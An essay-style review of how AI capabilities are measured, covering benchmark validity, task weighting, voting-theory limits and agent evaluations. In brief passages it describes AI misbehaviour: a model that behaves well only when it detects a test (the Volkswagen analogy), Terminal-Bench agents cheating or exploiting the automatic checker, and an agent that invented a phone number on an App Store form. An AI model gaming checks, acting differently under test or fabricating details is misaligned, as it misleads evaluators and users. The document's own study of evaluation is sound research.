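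Borsboom's definition is also somewhat vague. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three authors, calls a test valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. The paper then examines three theories of what "measure" means, finds no compelling argument for any one of them, and concludes that the meaning of validity is partly indeterminate.

### From an idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels, which show where the vagueness enters. One example is a model's tendency to repeat its training data.

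The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a model reproducing its training data. The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition, such as reproducing at least 50 consecutive tokens of a training document word for word. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures that apply the definition, such as a set of prompts and a program that searches the training data for matches. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers, such as matches in 2% of replies.

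If the evaluators required 30 tokens instead of 50, the figure might rise to 3% without anyone having made a mistake. Counting translated passages could raise it again. These choices can matter a lot in copyright disputes. But Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, so others can find the choices only by studying the instrument. In metrology terms, these researchers never finish defining the measurand.

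Keeping the levels apart helps people see what they disagree about. In another of Wallach and colleagues' examples, evaluators count the demeaning remarks a model makes about certain social groups. Disabled people might object that the definition of "demeaning" doesn't cover calling them "inspirational", which is a fault in the systematised concept that people can notice without knowing how to program. An auditor might find a bug that leaves one kind of remark out of the total, which is a fault in the instrument.

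Two instruments that apply the same definition should agree, so if they don't, at least one is faulty. If the definitions differ, the disagreement may come from the definitions, the instruments or both. The MATH paper describes the benchmark's subject as problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper is concerned with what AI could contribute to mathematical research. A model could score 95% on MATH and 20% on FrontierMath, and both scores could be right.

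### "This model reasons at graduate level"

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and developers have presented scores on it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues would first ask whether a claim based on such a score is about a *criterion*, which an evaluator can observe directly, or a *construct*, an abstract property such as reasoning. The further the claim goes beyond the test results, the more evidence it needs.

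The most modest claim is that the model accurately answers questions like those in GPQA. This needs *content* evidence, which shows that the questions cover the subject properly. Specialists wrote GPQA's questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, but the writers may have neglected some subfields. If the claim extends to other settings, evaluators also have to check that the result holds with different question formats.

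The bolder claim that the model would pass a PhD qualifying exam needs *criterion* evidence that GPQA scores predict results on such exams. If they do, people can use the prediction without defining reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, although that paper does compare models with human experts.

The claim that the model *reasons* at graduate level is about a construct, and needs two further kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence would show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning, such as the judgement of experts who question the model in conversation. *Discriminant* evidence would show that the scores don't just reflect something else, such as memory for scientific facts. GPQA's designers tried to rule out fact-finding by testing the questions on non-experts who could use Google, but the time limit may have added difficulty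 unrelated to reasoning. A model may also have memorised far more than anyone could look up in that time.

AI benchmarks generally have weak discriminant evidence. Kearns points out that if a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics test, there is little reason to think it measures anything specifically mathematical. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from the same field correlate only slightly more strongly than benchmarks from different fields. Wallach and colleagues also cite evidence that scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

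To interpret such correlations, researchers need a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable results. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a *nomological network*, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research doesn't have an explicit one. Without it, nobody can say whether a model that is excellent at physics problems and poor at psychology problems reasons at graduate level. The 90% score on GPQA therefore gives the model's accuracy to within sampling error, but not a definite level of reasoning.

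### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated how often benchmark designers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, screening by GPT-4o mini and review by 29 experts narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

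About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 61% of the definitions described a combination of abilities, which leaves open how much each should count. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to appeared in 53% of the papers.

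Poorly chosen questions can undermine a benchmark even when it defines well what it measures. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever questions were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

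The review is good evidence that vague definitions are common, but its exact percentages are less certain. Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

### Estimating validity from the scores

Kearns wanted to replace general advice about validity with a statistical test. The thesis's *structured capabilities model* treats each score as the product of several capabilities plus an error specific to the task, and lets a model's size influence every capability:

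yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Lᵢₖ cₖⱼ + eᵢⱼ

cₖⱼ = wₖ ln nⱼ + rₖⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is model j's rescaled score on task i, and cₖⱼ is its level of capability k. The weight Lᵢₖ is how much the task depends on that capability. The model has nⱼ parameters, wₖ is the effect of size on the capability, and rₖⱼ is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. Two tasks that measure the same capability should both have large weights for it (convergent evidence), while a task that measures something else should have a small weight (discriminant evidence).

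Kearns fitted five capabilities to the 19 sets of reasoning tasks. Of the three main ones, one mattered most for counting and simple parsing, another for sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third for keeping track of changes over many steps. This analysis included model size. It fit slightly worse than the same analysis without model size on four standard measures, and better on two that penalise unnecessary complexity.

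Kearns then hid one set of tasks at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and predicted the top fifth of the hidden scores. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The new method did better than the earlier one on 12 of the 19 sets, but the improvement in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70% of the improvement came from one set of puzzles about people's schedules.

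This modestly supports the new method, and more strongly supports the general idea that capabilities estimated from some tasks help predict performance on others. It doesn't establish what the capabilities are, because Kearns interpreted them after seeing which tasks they affected, and all the tasks are multiple-choice. A third factor that reflected the ability to handle long questions, for example, might have much the same weights as one that reflected the ability to track changes.

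### How AI systems differ from exam candidates

Psychologists developed these methods for people, and in some ways AI should be easier to test. Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers can copy and share the code, data and models behind a result. They can also retrain a model on one kind of material and see which scores change. This provides the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom's definition requires and that psychologists can rarely get.

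Nguyen also distinguishes between reproducing a result and reproducing the conclusion drawn from it. Another laboratory may get the same 90% score from the same model and questions, but the conclusion that this model is better than its rival may not hold under a different set-up. AI systems are easy to copy, which mostly helps with reproducing results.

Developers also train their systems towards the tests. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith and no questions leak. If researchers keep only the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit that benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower when other researchers wrote new questions of the same kind. Scores on the same test may therefore be worse evidence of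 arithmetic reasoning in one year's models than in the previous year's.

An AI system may also behave differently if the prompt looks like a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. The laboratory readings could be accurate and repeatable, but they were bad evidence of what the same cars emitted on the road. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its safety score is likewise bad evidence of how it behaves in use, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem.

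AI models also don't form a settled population. This matters because the correlations that testers use as evidence depend on who takes the test. Psychologists can at least sample from the adults of a country, but Kearns notes that AI companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the models in use change quickly. It is unclear how to count near-copies. An earlier study that Kearns describes began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones, partly on subjective criteria. Another team could reasonably have kept a different set and found different correlations.

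### What engineers do

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities, risks, and impacts* proposes that AI evaluators specify each measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For example, "How safe is this chatbot?" might become "the share of this chatbot's replies to patients in March that recommended a dangerous dose". Evaluators would still have to define "dangerous", but the specification would make that need clear.

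Engineers also calibrate their instruments against known standards. A laboratory can check a scale with nothing on it and then with a certified one-kilogram weight. No AI system has a certified level of reasoning ability, so evaluators can't calibrate a reasoning test this way, though they can check that it accepts a correct answer and rejects an empty one.

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same object and check whether their results agree within their stated uncertainties. This is easy to arrange for an AI model that every laboratory can copy, and it would expose differences in prompts, settings and software. But if every laboratory used the GPQA benchmark, agreement would show only that they had run GPQA consistently.

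Engineers judge whether a measurement is fit for its purpose. A kitchen scale accurate to a gram is good enough for weighing flour but too imprecise to measure a five-milligram drug dose safely. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI. Developers want quick, detailed feedback, buyers want to compare products on tasks like their own, and regulators care about rare but serious failures.

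Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 medical questions. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to continue with a design. But a chatbot that gives dangerous answers to 0.3% of such questions would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in the test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it answered a million such questions a day, about 3,000 of the answers would be dangerous, so a regulator would need a much larger test.

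The comparison with engineering is limited because people who want to know how well a model reasons often need different quantities, while the cook and the pharmacist both need a mass and differ only in how accurately they need to know it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them, because of what the tests measure, which greater accuracy wouldn't change.

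The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has similarly cautioned in published guidance that evaluators should acknowledge the fundamental limits of measurement and rarely regard AI evaluation as solved, according to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of evaluation practice.

### Tasks that no agent passed

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a score of zero from every AI agent means that a task is too hard for them. Such a score seems to need less interpretation than most. The paper uses the records behind a new version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which cover 639 tasks and 28,801 runs that cost about $106,000.

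No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. The researchers examined three kinds of control run. One ran the task author's own solution, another submitted an empty solution, and in the third an agent tried to pass by any means, including cheating. They combined these with logs and reviewers' comments, and put each task into the first category that applied:

| What the records showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
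| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| An agent could pass only by exploiting the automatic checker | 4 |
| Too little evidence that the task was solvable | 21 |
| The author's solution passed, with none of these faults | 78 |

On one task, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in a technical fault before the agent had done substantial work. On another, agents failed 33 times although the task author's solution passed, and half of those attempts used more than about 275,000 tokens. Both tasks have a score of 0%, but only the second score is evidence that the agents couldn't do the task.

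Even the 78 surviving tasks support only a limited conclusion. For 53 of them, the author's solution had run only once. Some agents may also have failed while installing software, before reaching the part meant to be hard. The categories also depend partly on judgement, though moving the threshold for technical faults changed the result for only one to three tasks.

Low pass rates were just as hard to interpret among the tasks that the benchmark's reviewers rejected. Agents passed ambiguous tasks 17% of the time on average and broken or unstable ones 18% of the time, but a sound, difficult task could easily have a similar rate.

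The audit supports the view that a score needs an argument before it counts as evidence of a capability. It also suggests that some defects matter for almost any use. A task whose own solution fails is poor evidence of programming ability for developers, buyers and regulators alike. The purpose of the measurement matters more once such faults are gone. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge that a technically sound task may still not measure the most important capability, and they leave the choice of what to measure to benchmark publishers.

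### Whether this view gives up on truth

Even if validity depends on use, choosing a use doesn't guarantee that a test is valid for it. This matters because a realist may object that anyone could choose a convenient use and declare a test valid. For example, GPQA scores either predict results on a university's qualifying exam or they don't, whatever the university hopes. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes Borsboom's validity as a property of instruments and Messick's as a property of the inferences people draw. On this reading, the two accounts partly address different questions, and a person can care about both.

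The objection is stronger against counting consequences as part of validity. Suppose a test accurately measures how well models find security flaws, and criminals use the results to choose a model. Publishing the results may be a bad idea, but it would be odd to say the harm made the test less accurate. Wallach and colleagues count consequences as part of validity, though they say this part has a very different focus from the rest. Evaluators can ask separately whether a measurement is accurate and whether it has harmful consequences.

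The realist is also right that predictions are safer to rely on when someone knows why they work, because knowing only the correlation doesn't tell you when they will fail. If GPQA scores predict exam results because both depend on scientific reasoning, the prediction should still hold if the exam's format changes. If they predict exam results only because larger models have done better on both, the prediction may fail for a small model trained specifically for GPQA.

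The university can discover a true and stable relationship between the two tests even if "graduate-level reasoning" has no precise value and philosophers and physicists still disagree about what reasoning is. If the university wants the score to stand for reasoning in general, it has to decide which kinds of problem count and how much each one matters, and it can't settle that by correlating the two exams.

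## Whether open-ended tasks leave general capability without a single value

An evaluator who wants one number for a model's general capability has to average its results on different tasks, and an average needs weights. Suppose model A scores 90% on coding and 40% on judgement, while model B scores 65% and 70%. If coding gets a share w of the weight and judgement gets the rest, the overall scores are:

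- A: 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w
- B: 65w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 5w

A leads when coding gets more than about 55% of the weight. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65. More questions would make the four scores more precise, but they wouldn't help anyone choose how much weight to give coding.

Even equal weights depend on how the evaluator divides up the tasks. Suppose they split coding into writing new programs and fixing old ones, and each model does equally well on both. Weighting the three categories equally then gives coding two thirds of the total weight, and A leads by about 73 to 67.

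Statisticians who measure inflation combine many price changes into one number by weighting each product by how much households spend on it. General capability has no similar record for weighting tasks. The tasks an AI system might face include ones that nobody has thought of yet, and the list has no end. Equal weights are impossible on an endless list because the weights must add up to one, but their total is infinite if each weight is positive and zero if each weight is zero.

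### A weighting based on simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt to find weights that don't depend on anyone's purposes. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or job in which an agent acts and receives observations and rewards in return. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a reward for each correct guess. Their formula is

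Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π).

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights shrink fast enough to keep the infinite sum below 1.

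Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then 58. Intelligent people choose 10 because the pattern behind it is simpler, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for preferring simpler patterns too.

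The measure ranks some agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K, which can't be calculated exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test, but a quantity can have a definite value that nobody can compute. A more basic objection is that simplicity may be the wrong basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as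 the reason for weighting them by simplicity.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. They regard K as nearly independent of the machine, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator placed in front of it, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. But K is in the exponent of each weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

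A reference machine could use the one-bit program "0" to describe chess and, for any program starting with "1", run the remaining bits on the original machine. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and every other environment would have half its previous weight. Deep Blue would outscore almost any agent that plays chess badly.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how far such changes can go. AIXI's expectations also come from a reference machine, so there is a different AIXI for each one. For any margin of error, however small, they proved that:

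- whichever machine sets the weights, an AIXI built with some other machine scores within that margin of the lowest possible score;
- for any AIXI, some machine sets weights under which it scores within that margin of 0, while the best agents score within that margin of 1;
- for any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow), some machine sets weights under which the policy scores within that margin of the highest possible score.

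"Do nothing" is a computable policy, so under some weights doing nothing is almost as intelligent as anything can be.

To prove the second result, we construct an environment that gives no reward forever after the action this AIXI chooses first, and the maximum reward after any other. We then choose a machine that assigns this environment nearly all the weight.

Universal intelligence is still defined despite these results, because each agent has exactly one score once someone chooses a machine. The results also don't show that ordinary agents' scores vary much between ordinary machines, since Leike and Hutter call the machines in their main constructions unnatural.

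The problem doesn't extend to prediction either. When the same kind of weighting is used to predict a sequence, changing the machine changes the limit on the number of errors by only a constant. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so it can recover from bad starting assumptions. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may never try it and so never learn that it was safe.

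A single universal score would require a good reason to call one machine natural. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities for machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Another proposal allows only machines with short translators to and from an approved machine, but someone still has to choose the approved machine.

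### No free lunch

If the number of possible problems is finite, an evaluator can give them all the same weight and avoid choosing a reference machine. But then no method is better than any other on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search problems in 1997 and called the result a *no-free-lunch theorem*. It applies to methods that look for a good option by testing options one at a time, where there are finitely many options and possible scores. Any two methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well after the same number of tests, when averaged with equal weight over every possible way of assigning scores to options. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples.

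A small prediction problem shows why. There are 16 four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s. A program sees the first three digits and predicts the fourth. Every three-digit opening belongs to two sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any fixed rule, such as "repeat the last digit" or "always say 0", is right for exactly 8 of the 16.

The proof is sound, but many researchers reject its equal weights, which make the first three digits useless as evidence about the fourth. In larger problems, almost all the possibilities are patternless, and weighting them equally makes it impossible to learn from experience. Real tasks have patterns, and some systems are better at learning them. Legg and Hutter likewise exclude environments that no program can describe, partly because most of them would have little structure to learn. Some AI systems can therefore be more capable than others, but the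 theorem shows that one can be better on average only if some problems count more than others.

### Combining results from many benchmarks

Evaluators can avoid deciding how many points on one task are worth a point on another by using only the rankings. Each task or metric then acts like a voter, and the models are the candidates. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, using results from a framework called HELM that also records speed and the length of answers. In formal logic, three models ranked as follows:

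| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 ranks above Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 ranks above GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4 on two. A majority vote across the metrics therefore produces a cycle, with no model ranked best. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

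The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates and at least two voters, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while also meeting three conditions. The rule must put candidate A above candidate B whenever every voter does, it must not let one voter always decide, and its order of A and B must depend only on how the voters rank those two.

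*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmarks that use only rankings. These usually score a model by how often it beats the others, which violates the last condition. In one of the paper's examples, two models are tied across nine tasks until a new model is added. One of the tied models beats the new one on six tasks and the other beats it on all nine, which breaks the tie even though neither model has changed.

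This also happens with real models. On the MMLU questions about world history, Gordienko and colleagues averaged the rankings for accuracy, speed and brevity. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen models already ranked. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, partly because Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), the plain average is the default for MMLU and for two older language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. But critics point out that improvements on different tasks may not be comparable. A plain average avoids the theorem by assuming that a point is worth the same on every task, which is itself a choice of weights.

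Zhang and Hardt measured how much such choices matter for seven benchmarks that average scores. They calculated how much the ranking of models differed between tasks in each benchmark, and how much replacing some correct answers in the answer keys with random ones could change the overall ranking. Random answers bring the models' scores on a task closer together without changing their expected order, so they have the same effect on the overall ranking as giving the task less weight.

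The more the tasks disagreed, the further the ranking could move, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two measures of movement. For eleven benchmarks that use only rankings, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models instead, and the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. They call this a trade-off between diversity and stability. A benchmark that copied one task a hundred times would be perfectly stable but would measure only that task.

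Their figures describe the worst case, because they searched for the most disruptive changes and allowed nearly all of a task's answer key to be random. On OpenLLM, a varied set of six tasks, these changes could move a model 86% of the way through a ranking of 100 models. When at least half of every answer key had to stay intact, a model could still move 45% of the way. That limit is equivalent to starting with equal weights and never letting one task count more than twice as much as another.

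### Weights within a single benchmark

A benchmark on a single subject also gives weight to different levels of difficulty, because its questions are not equally hard. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of weight along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, with each question adding an equal share at its own level of difficulty.

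The same two models can therefore score similarly on a benchmark of mostly easy questions and very differently on one of mostly hard questions. Neither mix is wrong unless someone has said which one they care about.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how misleading the wrong mix can be:

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the intended mix| ≤ L × W.

W is the average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the intended mix. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, W is about 0.16 if the intended mix is spread evenly over the scale. If L is 0.5, the gap on MATH-500 can differ from the gap on the even mix by up to 0.16 × 0.5, or about 8 points, so a model that leads by more than that on the even mix will also lead on MATH-500.

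They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks, and W was at least 0.10 for 10 of the benchmarks. They also looked for stretches of the difficulty scale with no questions. On AIME24, which has 30 questions, the five longest empty stretches cover half of the scale. If a model improved only within one of these stretches, its score might not change, and rerunning the same questions wouldn't reveal the improvement.

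Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of difficulty only as a default for people with no particular purpose. They prove that it gives the best worst-case protection when nobody knows at which difficulty two models differ. However, whether a spread is even depends on the assumed link function, and a perfect spread still wouldn't determine how much coding should count compared with judgement.

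### From general benchmarks to open-world evaluations

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argued that no benchmark can measure progress towards general AI, although researchers at the time often treated high scores on a few famous benchmarks as such progress. The title refers to a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. After several rooms of oddly sorted objects, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. A benchmark is similarly a finite collection that somebody chose, so it can't represent ability in general, however useful it is for the tasks it contains.

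Since then, benchmark designers have mostly responded by building larger collections of tasks, such as HELM and BIG-Bench. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) proposes pooling individual questions from many sources and combining the rankings of models on them. This reduces the influence of any one designer, but the mix then depends on which questions people happen to contribute. Nguyen instead suggests that debates would be clearer if we had separate words for the different facets of intelligence, such as reasoning and efficiency.

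In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend studying a few long, messy, real tasks in detail alongside benchmarks. In these *open-world evaluations*, people may help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The researchers then read records of the agent's actions instead of relying on a single score.

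For their first experiment, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were more interested in the forms, certificates and review process than in the programming. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

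The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went to repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Setup took another $50 and about eight hours of work. Partway through the wait, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People had to step in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' requirement that they approve the release, or a software crash. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details it already had. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have left out all of this.

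Open-world evaluations gain this detail but lose the ability to rank models reliably. Each usually involves a single run, and two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. Teams also differ in when they help the agent, and information on the internet changes, so repeating the test a year later wouldn't be a fair comparison. Running enough tests to fix this would often be too expensive. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues mention, Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, at a cost of about $20,000.

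An open-world evaluation avoids the weighting problem because it doesn't produce an overall score. Researchers still have to choose which tasks to try, and readers have to decide what one published app implies about other work.

### When the choice of weights matters less

One model can outrank another whatever the weights, but the size of its lead still depends on them. If model C scores 95% on coding and 75% on judgement, it beats both A and B under every weighting. Its lead over A ranges from 5 points if only coding counts to 35 if only judgement counts.

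Evaluators also cannot check that a model is dominant on an endless list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, someone can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. It is reasonable to ignore such contrived environments, but doing so assigns them zero weight.

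A realist can also point to the strong correlations between benchmarks. If one model scores 80% on coding and 78% on judgement and another scores 60% and 57%, the first leads by 20 to 21 points however the two scores are weighted. Zhang and Hardt's results support this reply, since the rankings changed less on benchmarks whose tasks agreed. Even partial agreement can be enough to prevent the circles that majority votes produce. Gordienko and colleagues show that these circles disappear if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked.

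But correlations across a wide range of models are a poor guide to the few at the top, where gaps are small and may favor different models on different tasks. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared leading models on ten leaderboards. It tested whether the model with the better average led by a margin that wasn't tiny compared with how much the gap varied between tasks, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and stayed ahead if a fifth of them were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one of these tests. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models. They were also about as common with 7 subjects as with all 57, so adding similar tasks evidently doesn't make the weights given to tasks matter less.

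The most practical reply is that the weights can be chosen to suit a purpose. A company whose work is 70% coding and 30% judgement should score A at 75 and B at 66.5, while one with the opposite mix should score them at 55 and 68.5, and both pairs of scores are right. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) includes user-requested weights in its account of benchmarks. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes designs for leaderboards based on users' votes that represent groups with different preferences instead of combining their preferences into one ranking.

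A purpose can also justify ignoring most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with extensive built-in knowledge about Earth would do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Someone buying a self-driving car doesn't care how well its driving system would do in environments unrelated to driving.

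Someone who asks about capability in general hasn't given a purpose that would determine how to weight different tasks, so there is no basis for a single value. Even a definite purpose may give only a range of weights. If a company expects coding to be between 40% and 60% of its work, A scores between 60 and 70 and B between 67 and 68, so either could be the better choice. If it expects between 60% and 80%, A scores at least 70 and B at most 67, so the company can choose A without settling on an exact weight.

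## Whether different measurements of the same models agree

An evaluator who has chosen a purpose and a set of weights still needs accurate scores to weight. A common way to check a measurement is to measure the same thing by another method and see whether the results agree.

The classic example is the counting of molecules. Around 1900, some leading scientists still regarded atoms and molecules as convenient fictions. The physicist Jean Perrin gathered estimates of Avogadro's number, roughly the number of molecules in 18 grams of water. One method used how tiny grains settle at different heights in a liquid, another used the blueness of the sky, and others used radioactivity and the glow of hot objects. Perrin's 1913 book *Les Atomes* lists results that mostly fall between 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. Such different methods would have been very unlikely to agree this well if molecules didn't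 exist, and most of the sceptics came to accept that they did.

Philosophers still argue about how much agreement proves. Scientists use theories to build their instruments and then use the instruments to revise the theories, so a sceptic may suspect that measurements agree only because scientists adjusted their theories and instruments until they did. Alistair Isaac, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019), accepts that measurement involves such loops but defends a limited realism. He argues, roughly, that although people choose the units and the theory, successful measurement still gives us knowledge of "fixed points", stable features of the world that don't depend on our interests.

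Agreement is much weaker evidence when the methods share a source of error. For this argument, two methods are independent if a mistake in one gives no reason to expect the same mistake in the other. Suppose each method has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of 100 methods has a typical error of 10 / √100, or 1 point. But if the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is

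10 × √(0.5 + 0.5 / 100) ≈ 7.1 points,

and adding more methods of the same kind would never bring it below about 7.

AI evaluations can share errors for many reasons. They often use tasks that a program can mark, their questions may have leaked into the same training data, and their designers look for tasks that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

### Repeating one method

METR partly repeated its own measurements in January 2026, when it revised the tasks behind its time horizons. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 and estimated 14 models again. These are four of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

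| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, so progress looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 dropping from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the better tasks worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Because METR changed what it was measuring, 138 and 214 minutes could both be right for GPT-5.

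Nearly all the new estimates fall within the old intervals. The exception in the table is the November version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The old intervals describe how much an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept most of the old tasks, so the new estimates were fairly likely to fall within those intervals.

The revision did reduce sampling error for strong models. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest, so those lengths are less certain.

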